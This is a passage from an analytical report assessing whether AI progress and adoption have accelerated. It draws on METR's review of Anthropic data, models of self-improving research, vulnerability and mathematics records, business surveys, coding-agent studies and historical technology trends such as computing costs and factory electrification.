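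Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers speed up too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis within weeks.

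His reason is believable, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the stronger claims. The public evidence supports a speed-up on one company's benchmark index. The claims about AI's share and the absence of obstacles rest on METR's judgement of material the public can't see. METR's record is a reason to give that judgement weight. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of its models, and it published criticism of the company. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

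It is unclear which way Anthropic's interests would have biased the result. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration supports that call. But Anthropic had a reason to avoid this finding too, because crossing a threshold in its own safety policy is inconvenient for any developer.

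### Whether the loop can sustain itself

METR had thought a clear speed-up would be surprising. Research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and much past progress needed more compute, so going faster without faster compute growth requires a lot more of some other input. AI labour could be that input, but even then progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating.

Economists have a way of posing the problem. The economist Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss a new model of it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), which appears among METR's *Notes*. The model asks whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to sustain itself. A simplified version of the usual reasoning needs only two numbers. Let *A* be the quality of AI methods and *R* the amount of research effort. The yearly growth rate of *A* is

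g = c × R / A^β,

where *c* is a constant and β measures how much harder research gets as methods improve. With β = 1, every doubling of *A* makes further growth twice as hard, and a fixed team of researchers gradually slows down. Now let better AI add to research effort, so that *R* grows in proportion to A^ε. Then

g = c × A^(ε − β).

If ε is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. With β = 1, the growth rate rises by 15% for every doubling of *A* if ε is 1.2, and falls by 29% if ε is 0.5. In the second case, growth fades unless the company adds people or chips.

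In either case, a company's pace could double when AI help first arrives. A twofold speed-up in October 2026 is therefore weak evidence about ε and β, which determine what happens next. Progress also depends heavily on the chips available for experiments. If testing each new idea takes a thousand chips for a week, and a model produces ideas ten times as fast, most of the extra ideas will wait to be tested. Models that choose their experiments better, as they increasingly do in TasteVal, would shorten the wait.

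METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no significant one likely to take effect within 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The claim is also modest, because 12 months is short compared with the years that new data centres and power connections take. Still, it is some evidence against an early slowdown, and several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading it.

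### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up research in general, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), by Cunningham and Nate Rush, collected records from software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for changes in slope from about January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the authors warn that some mistakes probably remain.

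The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit. The table covers the two companies and two open-source projects for which the study gives detailed counts. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library. The fourth column compares the 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, with the 2025 count.

| Source | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate against 2025 | Credited to AI |
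|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1.3% |

These breaks are clear without a statistical test, and for cURL and OpenSSL the records also point to AI as the cause. But the flaws credited to AI do not account for the whole increase. Excluding all of them from cURL's total leaves 21, and the yearly rate is still nearly five times that of 2025. People may be using AI without saying so, or looking harder because they fear that attackers have AI too.

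The extra flaws are not all trivial. Two of the nine flaws found in cURL in 2025 had a severity above "low", compared with 14 in the first half of 2026. However, the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly. One database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. Exploitation often comes months or years after discovery, so this gap may close.

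Mathematics has probably sped up as well, though discoveries there are harder to count. Combinatorics papers posted to the main preprint server averaged 368 a month in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Much of the increase could be because papers have become easier to write, not because there are more discoveries.

Old lists of open problems are a stricter test. Researchers solved 13 problems from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, a little under two a year. After he revised the list in December 2025, two more full solutions and one half solution appeared by August, and AI models produced or helped with two of the three. At the old rate, three or more results in eight months would occur by chance about one time in eight, which supports Cunningham and Rush's view that such lists provide weak evidence. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture,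 which a mathematician found with Claude Fable, somewhat strengthens the case for a speedup.

None of the seven algorithm series shows a clear change. The series for the chess program Stockfish is perhaps the best of them, because testers play 20,000 games with each new version against the same fixed opponent on the same hardware. Since 2013, Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. If AI had doubled that pace in January 2026, Stockfish should have gained close to 60 points by August instead of the 30 expected at the earlier pace, a difference that would be easy to detect over 20,000 games. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, a 0.6% speedup.

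The nanoGPT speedrun is closer to the work AI companies do. Competitors try to train a small language model to a set level of performance in the least time on fixed hardware. After most of a year with little progress, there have been regular gains since September 2025. However, AI is credited in only five contributions, which account for a fairly small part of the total gain.

The negative result is weaker than a count of seven series suggests, because perhaps only three or four of them could have revealed a speed-up within seven months. Figures for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, come out once a year, so a change in 2026 could not have shown up yet. The record in a contest to compress a Wikipedia file has not changed since October 2023. Mathematicians have lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication by only 0.0024 since 2010, which suggests that doubling the effort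 might produce no visible change.

Cunningham and Rush offer four explanations for the difference between fields. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities. AI may be better suited to that kind of search. Some discoveries may stay secret, and some of the data may be too poor to show a change.

Spending seems a strong candidate to explain why progress differs across fields. Anthropic alone donated up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while speedruns and chess programs depend largely on volunteers. Spending would also explain how Anthropic could speed up its own research while public algorithm projects did not get faster, since Anthropic has both the best models and the budget to run them.

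Secrecy would also help reconcile the two. AI companies have little reason to publish an improvement that makes training cheaper, and Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model will help build frontier language models. The improvements companies do announce are small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one frequently used calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. If methods improve threefold a year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress at that rate. Doubling the pace would take more than a hundred such gains a year, so companies either have many they don't announce or have some that are much bigger.

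## Use of AI by firms and workers

Whether use has changed depends mostly on organisations outside the AI companies. Surveys are the main evidence, and three taken in the United States in late 2025 measured adoption in different ways. One found that 18% of firms used AI, another that 41% of workers used it, and the third that 78% of workers had an employer that used it.

### Two Census questions

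When the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Two years later, the share was nearly 10% on the same question. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI used "in any of its business functions", and the share was about 18%. By July 2026 it was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

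The jump from 10% to 18% is a level shift caused almost entirely by the change in the survey question's wording. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by Ramp, a vendor to businesses, points out that the old question missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that when the question changed, reported use rose by 47% among professional-services firms and by 159% among manufacturers. Presumably many manufacturers were using AI in the office but not on the production line.

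Whether adoption has sped up depends on how one measures speed. The share of firms using AI can't keep doubling, because it can't pass 100%. If adoption follows a simple S-curve, the number of firms that use AI for each firm that doesn't (the odds) grows by the same factor every year.

| Period | Question | Share of firms | Points a year | Growth of odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 to Sept 2025 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% to 9.6% | 3 | 1.7× |
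| Nov 2025 to July 2026 | Any business function | 18% to 22% | 6 | 1.5× |

Adoption is rising twice as fast as before in percentage points, but the odds of adoption (the ratio of adopters to non-adopters) are growing slightly more slowly. The size of that slowdown is uncertain, since rounding alone could put the growth factor for the later period anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6. An S-curve gains more percentage points each year as it nears its middle, so the faster rise in points does not indicate a break from the earlier trend.

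Firms also anticipated the increase. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, reports that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which it did. A sudden shift would probably have surprised them.

### Firms, workers and hours

The gap between 18% and 78% seems to come from weighting. Only 0.9% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers. If only those firms used AI, about 1% of firms would be using it, but 56% of workers would work at a firm that does. Allen thinks such differences probably explain most of the disagreement between surveys.

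Weighting by employment raises the Census figure for the same winter only from 18% to 32%. The remaining 46-point gap may arise because the 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, who may know more about what their firm is doing or may feel pressure to report that it uses AI. Allen also suggests that people answering the Census have more substantial use in mind.

How intensively AI is used matters more than how many people or firms use it when judging whether use has changed. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Daily use had grown by 32% in a year and any use by 31%, so use was spreading without becoming noticeably more intensive. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Later surveys of workers disagree on whether work use is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How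 fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one that found a fall and two that found a rise towards 50%.

### Experimenting, piloting and scaling

The consultancy McKinsey asks more directly about depth of use. Respondents say whether their organisation is experimenting with AI, piloting it or scaling it, which roughly means trying a tool, testing it in limited real work or deploying it widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that among organisations using AI, the share still experimenting fell from 32% to 22% in a year, while the share scaling rose from 38% to 44%.

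These labels are loose, since a bank that gives every employee a chatbot and a bank that lets AI settle claims could both answer "scaling". McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI use. In 2017 it meant AI in a core part of the business or at scale, and it now means regular use in at least one function. The survey's long-run rise to 89% therefore can't show when a new phase began.

Use of AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a job by themselves, has changed the most. 40% of respondents in firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. With 595 such respondents, chance could move the figure by about four points either way, so the rise is probably real for this sample, but the sample may not represent large firms in general. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. "Scaling" can mean use in a single department,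 and no more than 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in any one business function.

Reports that AI contributes to earnings have not become more common. The share of respondents who credit AI with any contribution to operating profit was 37%, against 39% in the 2025 survey, IT Brief Australia reported. That difference is within sampling error. A yes-or-no question would miss a firm whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4%, but the share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and reported a "significant" benefit was also flat, at about 6%.

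McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its finding that most firms gain little while a few that redesign their work gain a lot gives firms a reason to hire consultants. The flat profit figure is still somewhat more credible than the adoption figures, since executives have less reason to understate their own results. The executives' forecasts deserve less trust, since 32% expected in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% said in 2026 that it had.

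### Coding agents

A change in the use of AI is easiest to see in software development. The first coding assistant that could act as an agent appeared in 2024, and nearly all the big AI companies had one by spring 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026). *Agentic Very Much* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up six months later, found that adoption in new projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, was more than twice the level in the first study. Agents may suit new projects better than old ones, so some of the increase could come from the choice of projects.

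Some developers are no longer just trying AI out, since they have turned down paid work rather than do without it. METR found this when it tried to repeat an experiment from early 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When the new study began in August 2025, many developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put people off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The new estimates (18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, with both intervals including zero) are therefore nearly useless as measures of speed.

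He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

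By the end of the period, active developers were each submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's own measure, merged requests per engineer, increased 2.31-fold. The share of requests that the company labels as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

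How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Most of that increase is associated with accumulated use, and only a small part appeared when developers started using AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute a surge that AI caused in early 2026 to general changes over time. That may well be right, but developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

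The company paid for as much AI as its developers wanted, and spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. He and his colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The effect of adoption was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. An insurer with twenty-year-old software should expect an effect closer to 12%.

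### Activity and finished output

Developers can write more code without producing more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

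| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps has also grown in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four.

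Their explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the simplest version of such a model, with equal weights,

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of extra code can do better than that unless *H* grows too.

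The limit holds only while people do the checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, requests per reviewer doubled, and the firm responded by automating much of the review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which suggests that sudden failures did not become more common. Defects that take years to surface would mostly not show up in that rate yet.

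The gap between commits and releases also understates what the extra code has produced. A release may contain more than it used to, and the study leaves out software that companies build for themselves. This omission could be large, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house.

Workers' own estimates show a similar gap. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may be using AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Counts of code, prompts or agents can therefore show that use has changed, but they are a poor guide to the economic gain.

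### AI as a normal technology

The best-known explanation for such gaps is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, they expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and spreading them through society are separate processes that move at different speeds. A language model is an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals can adopt the editor quickly, but organisations have to change their procedures, and sometimes the law has to change too. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

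In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the difference between having a tool and relying on it. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

On this view, better models do not by themselves bring faster change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, says that readers who came to accept the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. By the same logic, the faster rise in capability since 2024 does not refute the thesis, but evidence about how organisations work could.

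*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. The speed of AI adoption is a stronger objection. According to Stanford's figures, use of generative AI at work or at home was 62% in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Coding agents went from a novelty to writing most of one company's code in about two years. That company also rebuilt its review process within months, although reorganising how people work is supposed to be the slow part of adoption.

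Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), that adoption in software is "exceptionally rapid", but they haven't changed their conclusion. They divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI has compressed the executing stage, but that people must still decide what to build and answer for the result, and that better models alone won't change that. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan added a larger qualification, saying that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, though he isn't worried about one.

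Narayanan and Kapoor's main quantitative evidence for the sandwich is Demirer's 30%, and it is weaker than they make it sound. They note that most software engineers work in-house at firms outside the software industry, but Demirer's study largely doesn't cover that kind of work. They also treat poorly supervised agents as rare enough to make the news when something goes wrong. At He's company, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, and nothing newsworthy seems to have followed. One enthusiastic firm can't disprove a thesis about what happens over decades, but it suggests that firms may hand over the delivery stage sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

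### A split by sector

Outside software, their account fits the data better. Allen gives figures for several sectors but reports some only as changes, so some of the levels below are calculated from those changes.

| Sector | Firms, old question | Firms, new question | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 23% | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 17% | 30% | 63% |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 12% | 40% |
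| All sectors | 10% | 18% | 41% |

Adoption also varies with firm size. Among the largest firms in information, professional services and finance, it is already 50% to 60%. Manufacturing is unusual in that few firms use AI but an average share of workers do. Large manufacturers employ most of the sector's workers, and some of them probably use AI without their firm counting it.

AI use in software development has clearly changed, moving from trials to large-scale production mostly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The increase in software that reaches users is much smaller than the increase in code. Across the economy, surveys show a gradual rise in AI use. McKinsey's figures show the same split, with 31% of respondents in technology companies saying they are scaling agents in software engineering, compared with 10% of all respondents.

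Finance looks like the sector most likely to follow. AI adoption in the sector more than doubled in the year to September 2025 and kept growing while adoption slowed in most other large sectors. A change of phase will depend more on banks letting AI complete work that an employee now has to approve than on how many banks use it.

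## Comparisons with earlier technologies

Other technologies have changed in how fast they improved, what drove the improvement and how they were used, and some of their records run for more than a century. These records can show what a new phase looks like once it is over, while AI's record is still too short to do so.

### The break in computing

Computing has one of the clearest breaks in trend on record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. He compared their speeds with that of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand and 80 seconds to multiply them. Before the Second World War, the best machines were 10 to 100 times as fast as that person. By 2006 they were about two trillion times as fast, and a dollar bought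 about seven trillion times as much computing as in 1850.

Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The table shows his slopes as growth rates.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01× | over a century |
| 1945–55 | 1.57× | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | 1.53× | 20 months |
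| 1965–75 | 1.44× | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | 1.24× | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | 2.10× | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84× | 14 months |

A Chow test puts the main break in 1944, although it can't clearly distinguish that year from the years around it. At about that date, Nordhaus changed his measure of performance from the speed of addition to formulas that count memory and other features. This change probably didn't create the break, because his index grew at almost the same rate as addition speed from 1900 to 1978.

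The evidence for the second speed-up, in 1985, is weaker. It also came close to a change of measure, this time to benchmark programs, and the check against addition speed ends before 1985. In a separate test of personal computers, performance per dollar grew by 52% a year in logarithmic terms from 1992 to 2002, compared with 62% in Nordhaus's index. Even the lower rate is well above the 37% average for 1945–80, so some of the speed-up remains.

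The break in the cost of computing in 1944 was larger than any in AI's record. The cost had shown almost no trend before then, but afterward it fell by more than a third every year. After five years computing was almost ten times cheaper, so an analyst in 1950 could have seen the break with little need for a statistical test. In AI, training compute began to grow nearly four times as fast around 2010, on a logarithmic scale, and the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024.

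The rate and cause of improvement changed together in the 1940s, as relays and then vacuum tubes replaced gears. Calculating machines had come into wide use much earlier, while they were still improving slowly. Manufacturers made about 6,700 of them in the 1890s, 120,000 in the next decade and 780,000 in the one after that. According to a 1909 report by Burroughs, which sold the machines, a clerk could add a column of figures six times as fast with one as without. That speed was evidently enough for thousands of offices to buy one. If AI spreads in the same way, firms could adopt it for everyday work while the models barely improve.

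### Moore's law

Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every year, and in 1975 he forecast a slower pace. The usual modern version, doubling about every two years, then held for decades while chipmakers replaced most of the techniques behind it. They changed the type of transistor, printed circuits with shorter and shorter wavelengths of light, and eventually built transistors upwards from the surface of the chip. In the mid-2000s, clock speeds also stopped rising much because faster switching produced too much heat, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead.

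Moore's law is an example of a chain of S-curves that adds up to a nearly straight line. AI looks similar where its rate of growth has held steady, as in frontier training compute since 2018. The analogy is weaker as a forecast because, for much of the Moore's law period, chipmakers and their suppliers planned around a shared timetable, so the next technique was often in development years before they needed it. AI companies have no comparable public timetable, and outsiders don't know what techniques they have in development.

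Moore's law also describes only one quantity. From 1982 to 2001, Nordhaus's measure of computing power grew 18% a year faster than the law would imply. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that when they included specialised chips and cloud computing, the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. Demand for AI chips rose sharply in the same years, so the size of the market can be a poor guide to the technical trend.

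### How often progress jumps

Breaks like that of 1944 may be rare, or they may be common and easily forgotten. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last revised substantially in 2020, looked for abrupt jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − years since the last value.

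AI Impacts measured jumps by how many years they were ahead of the earlier trend. For example, a measure might have been rising by 2 units a year, then risen from 600 to 800 in five years. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years gives a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of 10 years or more, called those of at least 100 years "large", and called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend.

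The study found 88 jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, spread over 20 of the trends. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused them. Those events include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987.

Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had a large, robust jump. That is an upper limit for technology in general, since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. They started with around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them from people who answered questions online (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It assumes that a stricter check would confirm a third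 of these, which would lower the share to 8%.

By this definition, AI did not jump in 2024. The record score on the ECI rose from 130.0 in June to 142.7 in December. At the rate of the previous four record-holders, 2.8 points a year, that gain would have taken four and a half years. It took about six months, so the jump was about four years. The two older AI series that AI Impacts examined had no jump of 10 years either. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition, and the best chess program was never much more than four years ahead of the trend in chess.

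However, measuring jumps in years of progress is better for finding sudden breaks in slow trends than in fast ones. Ten years of progress in the height of buildings is a few metres. Ten years of fivefold annual growth in training compute is a factor of nearly ten million, so hardly any conceivable event could produce a "moderate" jump in compute.

The features the ten events shared are more useful for AI than how often they occurred. Jumps were most frequent in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, with 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for all other measures. They were rarer in measures close to the purpose of the whole activity. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also noticed that several jumps occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean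 liner in 1909, so it would have made little difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic even if it had been able to fly that far. Aeroplanes got faster for 16 years before one could fly the 1,600 miles required. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ship.

The use of AI could change in the same way. A bank may have an employee check every claim until a model's error rate falls below some limit, and then stop. Even if the model's accuracy improved smoothly, the share of unchecked claims would go from zero to most within a year.

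Jumps were often followed by faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those a jump came at the same time. That is 14 of the 20 trends with a jump, compared with at most one of the 18 without. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and part of it may be an artefact, because a change of slope alone will also look like a jump if a series has a data point only every ten or twenty years. The pattern still mildly supports reading the ECI's rise in late 2024 as a jump followed by faster growth, which is what Epoch AI's two-line fit shows.

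### Steady improvement and the price of AI

Most technologies that improve do so at a fairly constant rate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six proposed laws predicted the later costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, computer memory and beer. Assuming that costs fall exponentially over time worked almost as well as the best law. Information technology followed the same kind of curve as the other technologies and differed only in speed.

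*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers a similar set of 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's collection of performance curves. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount for 53 of them. The exceptions include crude oil and nuclear electricity. There were breaks in trend, but they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

An exponential curve in AI is not evidence of a distinct phase, because beer also has one. AI's rate of progress doesn't have to match that of other technologies either. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites rates ranging from 3.1% to 65% a year.

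The natural comparison for these series is the price of AI. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. The next table compares these rates with Farmer and Lafond's.

| Product | Yearly fall in price (earlier price ÷ later price) |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 2.3× |
| AI tokens, cheapest models | 1.9× |
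| Hard disks | 1.8× |
| Transistors | 1.6× |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 1.6× |
| AI tokens, middle class | 1.6× |
| Solar modules | 1.1× |
| Milk (US) | 1.02× |

By this measure AI is an ordinary information technology. Its progress looks extraordinary only when measured by the cost of a fixed quality of answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two to three times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Using prices up to early 2025, Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In one of its slower examples, the price of matching GPT-3's score on the MMLU exam fell from $60 per million tokens in late 2021 to $0.07 three years later, or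 about tenfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count the whole cost of running a test, including the extra tokens that reasoning models use. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate and gives it a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

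These rates come from less than two years of data in one case and about three in the other, while the transistor series covers 38 years. They also depend heavily on the level of performance chosen. On a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. When only one expensive model can reach a score, the price of reaching it can fall a long way once competitors catch up, and Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would last. The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Nothing similar happened with milk or memory chips, and buyers of memory did not have to pay several times more each year for the newest kind.

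The best-performing law in the 2013 test was Wright's law, which says that cost depends on how much people have made so far and not on the date. With cumulative production *Q*,

cost = a × Q^(−w).

If production grows at a constant rate, so that Q = Q₀e^(gt), cost falls exponentially in time, as e^(−wgt), and the two laws give the same forecast until the growth rate changes. Suppose each doubling of production cuts cost by 20%, and production doubles every year. If production starts doubling every six months, cost will fall by 36% a year under Wright's law, but still by 20% a year under a fixed trend in time.

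It is unclear whether the AI spending boom is itself making model prices fall faster, and whether they would fall more slowly if spending slowed. Few earlier cases can help answer this, because production rarely speeds up or slows down so suddenly. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War, when governments abruptly increased production. The study found that extra demand lowered prices, as Wright's law predicts, but that a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well.

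### Why factories waited for electricity

We cannot tell from falling prices when users will benefit. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a class of inventions that spread across many industries, keep improving for a long time and make further invention worthwhile for their users. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* lists lasers, integrated circuits, computers and the internet among the recent examples. The makers and users of such technologies wait for each other, because a chipmaker earns more from a better chip if software firms will use it, and software firms write more ambitious software if they expect better chips.

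If AI is a general-purpose technology, its use should spread well beyond software, and users should have to spend heavily on adapting their own products and procedures before they gain much. Evidence against this would be AI use staying concentrated in a few industries for another decade, or models taking over whole jobs without the customer changing anything. In the second case, AI would be stronger than a general-purpose technology and closer to a supply of already trained workers.

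In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used electric motors to explain the delay between a technology's introduction and its productivity gains. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories, and they reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster during the 1920s, and David found that the spread of motors could statistically account for about half of that speed-up.

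In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft down to the machines. Owners built several storeys to keep the shafts short, and placed machines by how much power they needed. At first, most owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But rearranging a factory this way often required a new building, and the existing buildings still worked.

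The delay depends on how long the old equipment lasts. If firms reorganise only when their equipment is due for replacement, half of them will have done so after half its lifetime. That is 20 years for a factory that lasts 40, ten for an insurer whose software lasts 20, and two for a software firm that rebuilds its tools every four. This fits software development's lead over other sectors, and it is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, though not immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology relies on much the same mechanism.

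On David's account, firms that reorganise should gain much more than firms that add AI to their old procedures, and national productivity should rise years after adoption does. The account would be refuted if firms made large gains without reorganising, or if even thoroughly redesigned firms gained nothing over a long period. McKinsey's finding about firms that redesign their work fits the account, but well-run firms may simply be more likely both to redesign their work and to do well.

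### Investment booms and crashes

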